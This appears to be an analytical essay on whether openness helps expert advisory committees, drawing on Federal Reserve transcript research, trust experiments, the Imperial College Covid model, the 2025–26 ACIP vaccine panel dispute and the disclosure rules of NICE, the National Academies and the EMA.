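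Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had warned Congress against making the committee's discussions public. He said that members could not test half-formed ideas if those ideas would soon become public, and he feared that the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The change is well suited to research because it was not a response to any problem with the committee's discussions, and because there are full transcripts from before it, when members thought that nobody would ever read their words.

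Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these transcripts to study whether members became less willing to disagree. The committee's formal votes were nearly always unanimous or close to it, so they relied on what members said in discussion. They found that members voiced less dissent from Greenspan's proposals once they knew the transcripts would be published. In an earlier version of the paper, they set out to measure one cost of openness and accepted that openness could also bring credibility and accountability. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics site, they add that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were frequent before 1993 and that prepared statements became more common afterwards.

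Meade and Stasavage looked for a cost, but the same change might also have made members prepare better. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both effects, using meetings from the four years on either side of the change and the 19 members serving when it happened. They split each meeting into two rounds. In the first, members present their view of the economy, which they have had weeks to prepare. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates and to one another, so they have to improvise more. Better preparation should show up mainly in the first round, and conformity in the second.

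Many things change in eight years, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans. Publicity should affect newcomers more because, unlike someone with 20 years in the Federal Reserve system, they still have to make a reputation. The newcomer columns in the table show how much more a member reacted than a colleague with 20 more years of experience. All figures are percentages of the average level before the change.

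| Measure | Economic round, all members | Economic round, newcomers | Policy round, all members | Policy round, newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements | −10% (not significant) | −6% (not significant) | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −3% (not significant) | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | Not measured | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

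In the economic round, newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of subjects. In the policy round, they spoke less often, asked far fewer questions and kept closer to their colleagues' topics. Greenspan seems to have been right that the discussion would become more scripted, though he did not mention that members might also prepare more.

The fall in questions looks like the most serious loss. An expert who asks a question reveals that she doesn't know something, so one who is worried about her reputation would avoid asking. The effect on open dissent is much smaller and less certain. The 3.5% figure comes from software that learned which mix of subjects dissenting members tended to discuss, so it measures dissent only indirectly. For the committee as a whole, this measure barely changed. When Hansen and colleagues used the original hand-coded record of dissent, newcomers still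 appeared more reluctant to disagree, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence for better preparation also has a weakness. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic round rose by a similar amount, although the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Most of the other effects did not appear at the fake date, which is reassuring.

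### Did preparation outweigh conformity?

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured influence. A member scores highly if her colleagues, especially the influential ones, later take up the subjects she has raised. Newcomers' influence rose relative to that of veterans, by 2% to 7% within a meeting and by 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%. If newcomers had merely become more timid, their influence should have fallen. The researchers conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, and probably larger.

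That conclusion seems reasonable but not secure. The measure doesn't distinguish members who lead the discussion from those who follow it. Newcomers who stuck to the committee's usual subjects in the policy round would score as influential if the committee kept discussing those subjects at its next meeting, even if they had influenced no one. The results within a single meeting are harder to explain this way, because they compare what newcomers said in the economic round, where they had become more distinctive, with what others said later that day. But those gains are modest, and the effect on Greenspan within a meeting was at most marginally significant.

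None of these studies shows whether interest rates were better or worse as a result, or what members said to one another elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that experts who must publish verbatim transcripts will hold the real debate at a private meeting beforehand. They think this fits the Federal Reserve and present evidence for it. Fehrler and Hughes complain that two research teams used the same transcripts to support different theories.

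The Federal Reserve follows rules close to those of the Sunshine Act, which rule out a private meeting of the whole committee. This limited how much of the debate could move into private. Greenspan visited the governors who worked in his building one by one before meetings, but apparently not the presidents of the regional banks. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors from their data, the main results became stronger, so private talks with the chairman probably don't explain them. Many panels, including American advisory committees, have more freedom to work in private.

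### How far do interest-rate setters resemble risk advisers?

Interest-rate setters and risk advisers both interpret uncertain evidence in front of colleagues whose respect they want. The FOMC decides policy instead of advising on it, but Hansen and colleagues describe it under Greenspan as more like an advisory committee, with him making the decision. Like SAGE, it also had a strong habit of consensus.

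FOMC members and FDA panelists differ more in their working conditions. FOMC members set monetary policy for a living, meet eight times a year and have a large staff to prepare their material. Publicity could make them prepare more because they had the time and the help. A professor who joins a drug panel for one day has much less of either. FDA panels already meet in public, and one official still finds too many members unprepared. The benefit that Hansen and colleagues found may therefore be smaller on panels of part-time advisers, while the loss of candor could be just as large.

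The Federal Reserve also published its transcripts after a five-year delay, and its meetings had no live audience. Members had to worry about their long-term reputations, but not about the next day's headlines. The results therefore don't support a firm conclusion about live audiences, which could have a stronger effect. They also provide little evidence about threats or online abuse, which some pandemic advisers faced and which could silence even someone who doesn't care about her professional standing.

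Rate setters also get feedback sooner than risk panels do. Their inflation forecasts will look right or wrong within a year or two, and according to Prat this makes it safe to publish their advice. A panel that warns of a rare accident may wait decades to find out whether it was right. Until then, observers can judge its members only by whether they sounded sensible, which probably favors the conventional view.

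### Do disclosure laws chill advice?

Officials often say that freedom-of-information laws, which let the public request government documents, have a "chilling effect" that makes advisers more guarded. The US Supreme Court made a similar argument in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which arose from the Watergate scandal. It said that people who expect their remarks to become public "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The court offered "human experience" as its evidence, and it still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes.

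Lawmakers have generally accepted this argument when it is applied to documents. The United States, for example, has an exemption for internal memoranda. Prat notes that Britain's code of the 1990s allowed officials to withhold internal advice only if releasing it would make future discussions less frank. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 kept a version of this test. Officials can withhold material if a minister or other senior figure reasonably believes that releasing it would be likely to inhibit frank advice, but they must also show that the public interest favors withholding it.

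Many countries also keep advice confidential only for a time. Prat cites a survey of more than 30 countries with open-government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, releases working papers and internal recommendations once the government has carried out the decision. Temporary secrecy protects advisers from pressure during the deliberation, but they can still be embarrassed when their advice is released.

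British tribunals have accepted that a chilling effect is possible, but they are wary of general claims about it. In *Davies v Information Commissioner* (2019), the Upper Tribunal said that earlier cases called for "some caution" toward such assertions. Officials have a stronger case if they can explain why releasing a particular document would inhibit particular people. The argument is usually strongest while ministers are still deciding.

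Interviews have produced little evidence that openness makes officials less candid. Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit asked officials about the early years of Britain's Freedom of Information Act and reported in 2010 that they had found little sign of such an effect. In 2012, former ministers and senior civil servants told the House of Commons Justice Committee they were sure that people had become more careful about what they wrote down. The committee could not conclude with any certainty that the act was responsible.

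This evidence is weak in both directions. An official may not notice that she has become more cautious, or may not want to admit it, and a former minister who dislikes the act has a reason to blame it. Thin minutes can also result from haste or fear of leaks. If people respond to the law by writing less down while speaking as freely as before, the advice is unharmed but the record gets worse. That would make it harder for anyone to learn from the decision later, though this isn't the harm officials usually complain about.

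These inquiries also dealt mainly with government departments, where career officials give most of the advice. Outside experts have less to fear from a minister but may care more about their standing among other scientists, so the scarcity of evidence about civil servants doesn't prove that scientists on a panel speak freely.

### Conformity behind closed doors

Closing a meeting removes the public but leaves the chair, colleagues who may later review one another's grant applications, and perhaps somebody who reports to the minister. The worked example at the start of this section did not depend on who the observers were. If they are the chair and the officials who decide on reappointments, a weaker expert has the same reason to keep quiet in a closed meeting. She may even have a stronger one, because no outsider can credit her for being right.

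The best-known example is the American decision to back an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Visser and Swank draw on the psychologist Irving Janis's account of it. President Kennedy considered the plan in private with a small group of cabinet members, White House staff and officials from the CIA, which had designed it. The CIA officials presented it too optimistically, and several people in the room had serious doubts but either didn't raise them or gave way easily. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then on the White House staff, later admitted that he had hesitated to object because it might seem presumptuous for a college professor to contradict the heads of major institutions. Janis concluded that the group had enough information but its members failed to share it.

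The people in that room held back even though they had no reporters to fear. Secrecy alone did not cause their silence, and an invasion plan could hardly have been discussed at a public meeting. Something similar but milder happened at the Federal Reserve before 1993. Lawrence Roos, a former president of its St. Louis bank, said that a young bank president with a family to feed tended to be more moderate in opposing the governors. He said this years before anyone expected the transcripts to be released.

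Advisers can also conform to what they think a minister wants without anyone asking them to, as SAGE's modelers seem to have done over lockdowns. Secrecy was meant to shield them from lobbying, but it did not protect against this kind of conformity.

When newcomers at the Federal Reserve learned that outsiders would eventually read their words, they asked fewer questions and, if anything, became less willing to disagree with Greenspan, the chair. They now had to worry about outside readers as well as him. This experience offers little support for the view, sometimes held by supporters of openness, that an outside audience would free members to contradict the chair. That could still happen if the audience rewards independence, and Levy's model suggests that it sometimes will.

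## Does openness earn trust and catch errors?

Supporters of openness can accept that publicity makes some experts more guarded and still think openness is worthwhile because it earns trust and catches errors. These two benefits need separate tests, because a panel could win trust while giving bad advice or lose trust by admitting a mistake. In experiments, openness has had small and inconsistent effects on trust. There is better evidence that it catches errors, but most of that research concerns publishing the evidence a panel used rather than broadcasting its discussions.

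### Watching a decision, or hearing the reasons for it

In a typical experiment on trust, people read a short account of a decision. Researchers randomly vary how much the account reveals, then ask readers how fair the process was or how much they trust the institution. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) reported two such experiments at the University of Gothenburg, with opposite results, in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*.

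The first asked upper secondary students about a school conference where teachers, students and the principal set rules on mobile phones and on complaints against teachers. Each student read one of five versions:

1. The conference met behind closed doors and announced its decisions without explanation.
2. It met behind closed doors, but the representatives explained their reasons afterwards.
3. They explained their reasons, and students could also watch the conference by webcam.
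4. As in version 3, but students also read an extract in which the representatives reasoned respectfully and were willing to change their minds.
5. As in version 3, but the extract showed the representatives bargaining and making threats.

Students thought the first version less fair than all the others. Only the respectful debate scored higher than a decision made behind closed doors and then explained; being able to watch or reading the bargaining made no difference beyond a good explanation. In a fuller account, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can gain a lot of legitimacy just by carefully explaining a decision they made in private.

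In the second experiment, which used a harder choice, ordinary citizens read a newspaper article saying that health authorities would stop funding in vitro fertilization (IVF) and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some articles said that doctors had decided, others that politicians had, with or without consulting a panel of citizens. Trust in the health care institutions was highest among people who learned nothing about who made the decision or how it was made. They trusted the institutions significantly more than even people who read a favorable article about a decision that involved the citizens' panel.

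De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this with the idea of a taboo trade-off. People may accept that a health service has to ration care, but dislike seeing someone weigh one patient's chance of a child against another's mental illness. Readers who knew nothing about the process may also have imagined a better one than any the researchers described. Either explanation is awkward for risk panels, which must often compare deaths from a disease with harms from its treatment.

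Later work supports the idea that the effect of openness depends on the policy area. In a study of 1,032 participants, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) found that openness had different effects for decisions about culture and leisure than for decisions about traffic safety. Her thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, draws on five experiments and reports that openness can reduce legitimacy, most notably when decisions concern life and death.

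People may also be poor judges of how open a process is. In *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 participants, de Fine Licht varied both the real openness of a decision and what outside sources said about its openness. Participants who thought the process was open also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But participants' impressions of openness came largely from what the outside sources said, and real openness had no direct effect on acceptance. A panel could therefore publish everything and get little credit if commentators call it secretive.

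### How large is the effect?

In the most relevant test for regulators, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about the agencies that supervise financial markets, schools and health care (*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*). One group read only a general description of an agency. The other four also read that the agency had given a rule-breaking organization a second chance and then punished it. Some of these groups learned how the agency had reached the decision to punish, why, or both.

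Reading about the decisions raised trust in the education and health inspectorates, but there was no statistically significant increase for the financial regulator. The overall effect was small. The version people read accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust not due to other factors in the analysis (partial eta-squared = 0.020). Across the three agencies, giving reasons raised trust no more than describing the process or just announcing the decision. Giving reasons did raise trust more for the education inspectorate, whose decision readers found the most difficult.

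Even this modest result may overstate the benefit of openness. Everyone outside the control group read about an agency that eventually punished an offender, and readers generally approved of the punishment more than of the second chance. Some of them may have trusted the agency more because they liked what it did. An equally open account of an agency that missed the offense might have reduced trust.

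Other evidence is also mixed. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, an experiment with a representative panel of Germans, found that secrecy about negotiations reduced support for the resulting policy. In an experiment described in Bocconi University's *When policy transparency pays*, clearer information always improved people's understanding of a policy but made them more willing to pay a tax for it in only one policy area. Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Linking Transparency Knowledge and Citizen Trust in Government*, concludes that people's existing ideas about government matter far more than a single experience with one organization.

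These experiments all measure the response to a single text, so they can't show whether years of openness build a reputation, or whether secrecy like SAGE's eventually reduces trust in a panel more than openness would.

### Admitting uncertainty and bad news

Officials sometimes withhold doubts because they fear the public will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. This suggests that SAGE could have published its confidence ratings and ranges without losing much public trust.

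Bad news, unlike uncertainty, gives people a reason to act differently. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine that were either vague and reassuring or open about its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

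A health agency that measures success by next month's vaccinations could therefore conclude that honesty failed, although it might need that trust in the next emergency. A panel that only advises has less reason to worry about uptake, so it can more easily be frank.

A fall in trust is sometimes the right result. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that if openness reveals corruption, people ought to think less of the institution. They cite Bauhr, Grimes and Harring, who found that in relatively corrupt countries more transparency was associated with less trust. A panel should want people to trust it about as much as it deserves, but none of these experiments measured whether trust matched what was deserved.

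### The Imperial College model

The claim that openness catches errors is easier to test on a real case. In a report published on 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London warned of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything about Covid-19. The team's computer model simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces, with the infection spreading at random between people.

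The report was public, but outsiders could not inspect the code behind it. Ferguson said on Twitter on 22 March that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented C code, which he had written more than 13 years earlier to study flu pandemics. Programmers from Microsoft and the code-sharing site GitHub helped tidy it, and Imperial released the new version in late April, about a month after the lockdown began.

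Critics found that the code was hard to follow and had few automated tests, and that repeated runs gave different answers. Some of this variation was deliberate, because the model uses random numbers and the team averages many runs. But runs that start from the same random numbers should give the same result, and researchers in Edinburgh found that they sometimes didn't. The result could depend on whether the program built its simulated population from scratch or loaded a saved one. The developers fixed this bug.

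In a GitHub discussion, other critics called for retracting every paper based on the code, and an article in the *Telegraph* suggested that the model could be the most devastating software mistake of all time. The bug alone justified neither claim, because its seriousness depended on how much it changed the results.

Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at Cambridge, checked this at the end of May by running the released code and comparing the output with the numbers in the March report. Most differed by less than 5%, so the report's main results did not depend on a programming accident. However, he used the tidied version of the code, and his check could not show that the assumptions were right.

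The more important findings took longer. Ken Rice and colleagues, also in Edinburgh, reported in the *BMJ* in October 2020 that the model would have forecast the first wave well with an initial reproduction number of about 3.5, instead of the 2.4 mainly used in the March report. This number is how many people each infected person infects, on average, at the start of an epidemic. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of the model's 940 inputs, and that the model could magnify uncertainty in those inputs by up to 300%.

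| Problem | What outsiders needed to find it | When they could get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduction number too low | The report and good data on cases and deaths | Report on 16 March; the data improved over the following weeks |
| SAGE's estimate of the epidemic's growth too low | The minutes and the same data | Minutes on 29 May |
| Different results from the same random numbers | The code | Late April |
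| Heavy dependence on a few inputs | The code and a lot of computing time | Late April |

The first two problems probably mattered most. SAGE's minutes for 16 March recorded that cases might be doubling every five to six days, while later estimates were closer to three days. Over two weeks, cases grow about sixfold if they double every five and a half days, but about 25-fold if they double every three. Outsiders could challenge the Imperial figure as soon as the report appeared, without seeing any code. Publishing SAGE's minutes in March would also have shown critics which number to challenge, though the patchy testing data might still have kept them from proving it wrong in time.

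The team released the code too late to affect the lockdown decision, and the bug that outsiders found would not have changed the decision anyway. Researchers had used earlier versions of the model to study flu since the mid-2000s, so the team could have published the code then. Programmers would have had years to clean it up, although few might have bothered before the model became famous.

To make the corrections in the table, critics needed numbers, assumptions and code, and time to work on them. None of the corrections required listening to the modelers' discussions. A broadcast might have revealed that some experts already doubted the growth estimate, which would have shown outsiders where to look. But minutes that recorded the disagreement could have done the same without putting the experts on camera.

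Broadcasting can still help catch mistakes that don't show up in documents, such as a badly worded question or a member who misunderstands what a vote means. It is less useful if the real discussion moves elsewhere. De Fine Licht and Naurin repeat a remark by Margot Wallström, then a European commissioner, that "we are gaining weight" after cameras began filming EU ministers' meetings. The ministers had started having much longer private lunches beforehand.

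### An open panel under new management

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. It debates and votes in public meetings that anyone can watch online. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements. He said he wanted to restore public trust and cited the members' financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026), a newsletter of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group Kennedy used to lead.

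Because the members had to declare their interests, outsiders could check his reason. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that August that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The finding made his stated reason much harder to believe, though it did not bring back the old members.

Openness also exposed an error before the new panel's first meeting. The CDC had posted slides for a talk on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in a few flu vaccines. One slide cited a study of the preservative's effects on the brain, but the scientist named as the author told Reuters that the study did not exist. The CDC removed the reference. The panel then voted 5–1, with one abstention, to recommend only flu vaccines without thimerosal. Publishing the slides led to the correction but could not make the members consider it.

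Viewers could also see how the panel worked. In September it voted on how a federal program should cover a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, then reversed itself the next day after members had been confused about the question. In December it voted 8–3 to stop universally recommending a hepatitis B shot for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. Medical groups could follow the arguments and publish their own advice, and the American Academy of Pediatrics had already disagreed with the CDC about Covid-19 shots for young children.

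Much of ACIP's detailed work takes place in private working groups, and in the summer of 2025 officials excluded outside medical associations from them. Open meetings also don't help outsiders when officials make a decision without holding one. Kennedy dropped the recommendation of Covid-19 shots for healthy children and pregnant women in May 2025 without asking the panel, and in January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children without an ACIP vote.

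The AAP and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 District Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). He also set aside the new panel's votes and blocked the January cuts. Murphy found that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement for balanced membership and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. The Act also requires open meetings, but that requirement did not protect the old members because Kennedy's panel had met in public.

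Openness probably helped the plaintiffs, who knew who the new members were and what they had voted for. But the court's protection may not last. The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees, and at a hearing on 6 October the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained what authorized the block. Malone and Malone (2026), in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, also point out that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency replaced the members of two scientific panels in 2021, and that a court rejected claims that this had made them unbalanced. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees, so he is hardly neutral, but the precedent suggests that the balance rule does little to stop a minister who wants a different panel.

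Kennedy has not restored trust so far, as he promised to do. KFF, a health research organization, found that 63% of American adults trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information in September 2023. The share fell to 50% in September 2025 and 47% in January 2026. The polls cannot separate the effect of the new panel from that of other events at the CDC, such as the dismissal of its director in August 2025. But ACIP's meetings were public throughout, and trust still fell. Some people may have lost trust because they could see what was happening, which would mean that openness was working.

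The panel has not met since December 2025. Jaxen (2026), in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, reported in mid-November that the panel had canceled three meetings and scheduled the next for 24–26 February 2027, and that the CDC was seeking nominations for new members. The government has drafted but not released a report on childhood vaccine safety, and the CDC's director has indicated that she wants ACIP to assess it. Jaxen, a commentator sympathetic to Kennedy, argues that no law requires the government to wait for the panel before publishing. If he is right, the government could release the report now, and outside scientists could start checking it months before ACIP discusses it in public.

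## What arrangements lie between an open meeting and a secret one?

Outsiders catch most errors by reading a panel's evidence, and some experts seem to be more guarded in front of an audience. A panel might therefore do well to publish its evidence and hold part of its discussion in private. Several bodies have worked roughly this way for years, though they differ in what they keep private and why.

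### NICE: evidence in public, recommendations in private

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are worth their cost to England's National Health Service (NHS). Its committees have more power than most advisory panels, because the NHS normally has to fund a treatment within three months of NICE recommending it. NICE's *Developing the guidance*, a chapter of the manual that NICE last updated on 31 March 2026, sets out the usual steps for a new medicine:

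1. NICE announces the meeting at least 21 days ahead, and anyone can register to watch, usually online.
2. In part 1, which is public, members declare their interests and a few of them present the evidence. The committee then questions doctors, patients, the company and an outside group that has checked the company's analysis.
3. In part 2, which is private, members discuss confidential information. The chair can ask company representatives or experts to stay for this, but they leave before the committee agrees its recommendation. NICE staff remain and take no part in the decision.
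4. If the committee is inclined to refuse or restrict the medicine, NICE usually publishes a draft about four weeks later. Companies, patient groups and others can comment on it, and the committee then meets again in the same two parts.
5. NICE publishes unconfirmed minutes within 28 days. Committees normally decide by consensus, but the minutes note any vote.

The private session mainly protects the discounts that companies offer the NHS. NICE also has to withhold other figures that would let a reader work out the discount. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a new medicine has a list price of £50,000, the existing treatment costs £10,000, and the new one adds 1.25 QALYs. At list price, the new medicine costs £40,000 more, or £32,000 per extra QALY. If NICE published a discounted figure of £24,000 per QALY, anyone could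 multiply it by 1.25 to get an extra cost of £30,000, then add the £10,000 for the existing treatment to find that the NHS pays £40,000, a 20% discount.

NICE can therefore publish the QALY gain but withhold the cost per QALY, saying only whether it is above or below the level that counts as good value. If that level were £30,000 in this example, a reader would learn that the discount was more than 5% but not how much more. This seems a good compromise, since the public still learns whether the medicine counts as good value.

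NICE also limits what companies can redact. They cannot hide a study's methods, expert opinions or clinical data awaiting publication. If they withhold unpublished data likely to be fundamental to the decision, they normally have to describe in words what the data show.

But the committee agrees every recommendation in private, even those that involve no confidential figures, so commercial secrets cannot be the only reason. In another program, NICE has let the chair skip the private session when there is nothing confidential to discuss, so a committee can evidently decide in public in some cases.

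Some decisions also bypass the public meeting. If a company offers a bigger discount after a refusal, the chair can judge whether it is enough, and the members may then approve the new recommendation electronically. If a company offers a new price after NICE has published its final guidance, the committee meets in private and NICE does not announce the topic. The public may therefore watch the meeting that led to a refusal without seeing the price negotiation that reversed it.

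*Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, a 2021 critique, found that NICE's documents reveal a lot about individual decisions but often run to hundreds of technical pages. It found that NICE increasingly built ethical judgments into its methods, where committees no longer debated them openly. It also found that cost-effectiveness results often went unreported because of confidential discounts. The current manual is unlikely to change this, because it allows NICE to withhold those results in a wider range of cases.

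Another option is to refuse confidential evidence. *Published and unpublished evidence in coverage decision-making for pharmaceuticals in Europe*, a 2016 survey, found that eight of the 12 institutions that responded accepted commercially confidential data, but Germany's IQWiG, which assesses medicines, did not. *Evidence quality and uncertainties considered in appraisal documents of drugs* describes a plan to look in German documents for clinical data that NICE had redacted. If the data can be found there, redacting them in England protects very little.

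Israel's committee on health funding began to publish transcripts and admit health journalists after a decade of accusations in the media about vested interests, according to *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*. Journalists can question the committee's reasoning on the public's behalf, but members face nearly as much exposure as they would in an open meeting.

### The National Academies: a closed discussion and a reviewed report

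The US National Academies are private, nonprofit institutions that federal agencies often pay to study scientific questions. Their committees follow disclosure rules set by the *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* instead of the usual rules for federal advisory committees.

The National Academies appoint committee members provisionally and give the public 20 days to comment on the appointments (National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*). The committee then gathers information in meetings that are normally open, and anyone can inspect the written material that outsiders submit. It deliberates in private so that it can draft its findings, in the Academies' words, "free from outside influences". The public gets a brief summary of each closed meeting, including who was there. The drafts stay confidential, and outside experts review the report before the Academies publish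 it.

Under these rules, a federal agency may not use the Academies' advice unless the Academies disclose the required information, including the minutes of closed meetings and the reviewers' names (GAO, 1998). This sanction is unusually effective because it gives the agency that paid for a study its own reason to insist on disclosure. By contrast, a British committee that departs from its code only has to record why.

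Closed drafting protects unfinished thinking better than NICE's short private session, because a member can defend a conclusion at one meeting and abandon it at the next without explaining the change to a reporter. The World Health Organization designed its malaria policy committee similarly in 2012, with most discussion in open session and the recommendations drafted in private. It said this was to protect the committee from pressure (*Strengthening the policy setting process for global malaria control and elimination*).

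Readers of an Academies report see only the final version. If an early draft contained a stronger warning, they cannot tell whether the committee found an error in it, gave way to a reviewer or softened it to reach agreement. Outside review partly substitutes for public scrutiny, but the Academies choose the reviewers, who see the report only after the committee has largely made up its mind.

The Academies can also close the information-gathering stage. In May 2021 they closed two-hour sessions on consecutive days (National Academies' *Note on Information Gathering Sessions Not Open to the Public*). The notice cited the Freedom of Information Act's list of exemptions without specifying which one applied, so an outsider could not judge whether the closure was justified.

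The main official evaluation, *Federal Research* (1998) by Congress's audit office, GAO, came out less than a year after the new rules took effect. It examined why the Academies had wanted relief from FACA and how they were applying the new disclosure requirements. It is useful for checking compliance, but it does not show whether closed deliberation makes the reports better.

### The European medicines committee: private meetings, named dissent

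The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new medicines for the European Union. Its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use has one member from each EU country and up to five additional experts. The committee gives an opinion on whether a medicine should go on sale, and the European Commission makes the decision.

Under EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), one member leads the evaluation of a new medicine, and a second either critiques the first member's report or writes a separate one. The company can present its case in person, but the committee may not reach conclusions while the company's representatives are in the room. Other members should avoid contact with the company during the evaluation and must report any contact they have.

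The committee tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a medicine needs votes from more than half of the members eligible to vote, including those who are absent. Members who disagree with the opinion must give their reasons in writing. The opinion names them, and their reasons become public with the other evaluation documents.

The voting rule can make a result misleading to outsiders without those names. With 32 eligible members, 22 are enough for a quorum, but a medicine needs 17 votes for a positive opinion. If 16 of the 22 vote in favor and six against, the opinion is negative, even though nearly three-quarters of those voting wanted to approve the medicine.

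The FDA panel's 6–3 vote against the breast cancer drug camizestrant helps to show what each system reveals. Suppose the European committee considered the same evidence and split in about the same proportion, 21–11 against:

| What an outsider could learn | FDA panel (actual vote) | European committee (hypothetical vote) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who disagreed with the result | The three members who voted yes | The 11 members who voted yes |
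| Why they disagreed | Their comments in the discussion, and any explanation they chose to give after voting | A written statement of reasons, which is compulsory |
| What the majority thought | Each member's vote and comments | The committee's agreed reasoning |
| How the discussion developed | Live, with a transcript about a month later | Only what the minutes and assessment report record |
| Who was undecided | Members can abstain | Members must vote for or against unless they have a conflict of interest |

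The European system could therefore provide a better record of the minority's reasons, and the FDA's a much better record of how the panel reached its view. Written reasons are also easier to check than a remark made at the end of a long day. But when a member has serious doubts and still votes with the majority, the FDA transcript contains some record of those doubts, while in Europe there may be none.

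The FDA also reveals disagreement between its staff and its outside advisers, as it did over peptides. In Europe, committee members lead the evaluation themselves, so there is no separate panel whose advice outsiders can compare with the evaluators' view.

Naming only the dissenters may also discourage some members from recording minor objections, because a dissenter has to write a statement and see it published under her name, while joining the majority takes no extra work and attracts no attention. Fehrler and Hughes's experiment suggests that public votes can also make a private discussion less honest, though members in Europe have a professional stake in getting the answer right. National governments appoint most of these members and can renew their terms. The rules forbid governments from giving members instructions that conflict with their duties, but a member may still hesitate to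 dissent publicly from a position her government favors.

The rules of procedure do not require members to vote simultaneously. In an emergency, a member with connection problems can vote by email, and the chair and the other members see that vote immediately. It could influence anyone who hasn't voted yet, which is the problem the FDA set out to fix in 2007.

Companies also find out more than the public does. Before any formal vote, the committee tells the company which way it is leaning. A company that expects to lose could then withdraw its application, leaving no opinion to which dissenters could attach their reasons. Members have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave the committee. The minutes also omit some material, and those of an April 2020 meeting carry a notice that they leave out commercially confidential or sensitive information (EMA's *ORGAM minutes for the meeting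 on 20 April 2020*).

### Minutes that give the arguments without the names

Many British advisory committees protect individuals by leaving their names out of the minutes. Under the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils*, which the government updated in March 2024, minutes should record differences of opinion without attributing them to anyone, though dissenters can ask to be named. If members cannot agree, the record should include the majority and minority positions, the reasons for each and the remaining uncertainties.

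The code treats ministers differently. They can attend as observers, but the published minutes should detail what they contributed. The distinction is sensible because experts may need protection from pressure, and ministers might apply it. If SAGE had followed a similar rule for political advisers and published its minutes promptly, the public would have known about Dominic Cummings's attendance much sooner.

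Individual committees can depart from the general practice. COT (2020), a draft code for the UK's committee on toxic chemicals, made the chair responsible for ensuring that minutes recorded "where appropriate, the views of individual members".

When the government withheld SAGE's minutes in 2020, the code then in force allowed minutes without names, as The New European reported in *Government refuses to release minutes of coronavirus meetings between ministers*. Under the current code, SAGE is not formally a scientific advisory committee, and several sections do not directly apply to it. The code's requirement to record minority positions may therefore not bind SAGE in the next emergency.

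Leaving names out of the minutes protects members less well on small panels of specialists. If a committee publishes its membership and has only one statistician, readers will probably guess who objected to the statistics. The minutes could describe the objection more vaguely, but outsiders would then find it harder to check. Delaying publication sometimes protects members better, although the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that the prospect of publication affects what people say even when it is five years away.

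Unattributed minutes also make it harder to link members' opinions to their interests. Readers of British minutes may know that one member consults for a company and that somebody defended its product, without knowing whether it was the same person. The code reduces this problem: members should withdraw from discussions in which they have a conflict, and the minutes must record the withdrawal. These rules don't help if a member fails to declare an interest or the committee underestimates its importance.

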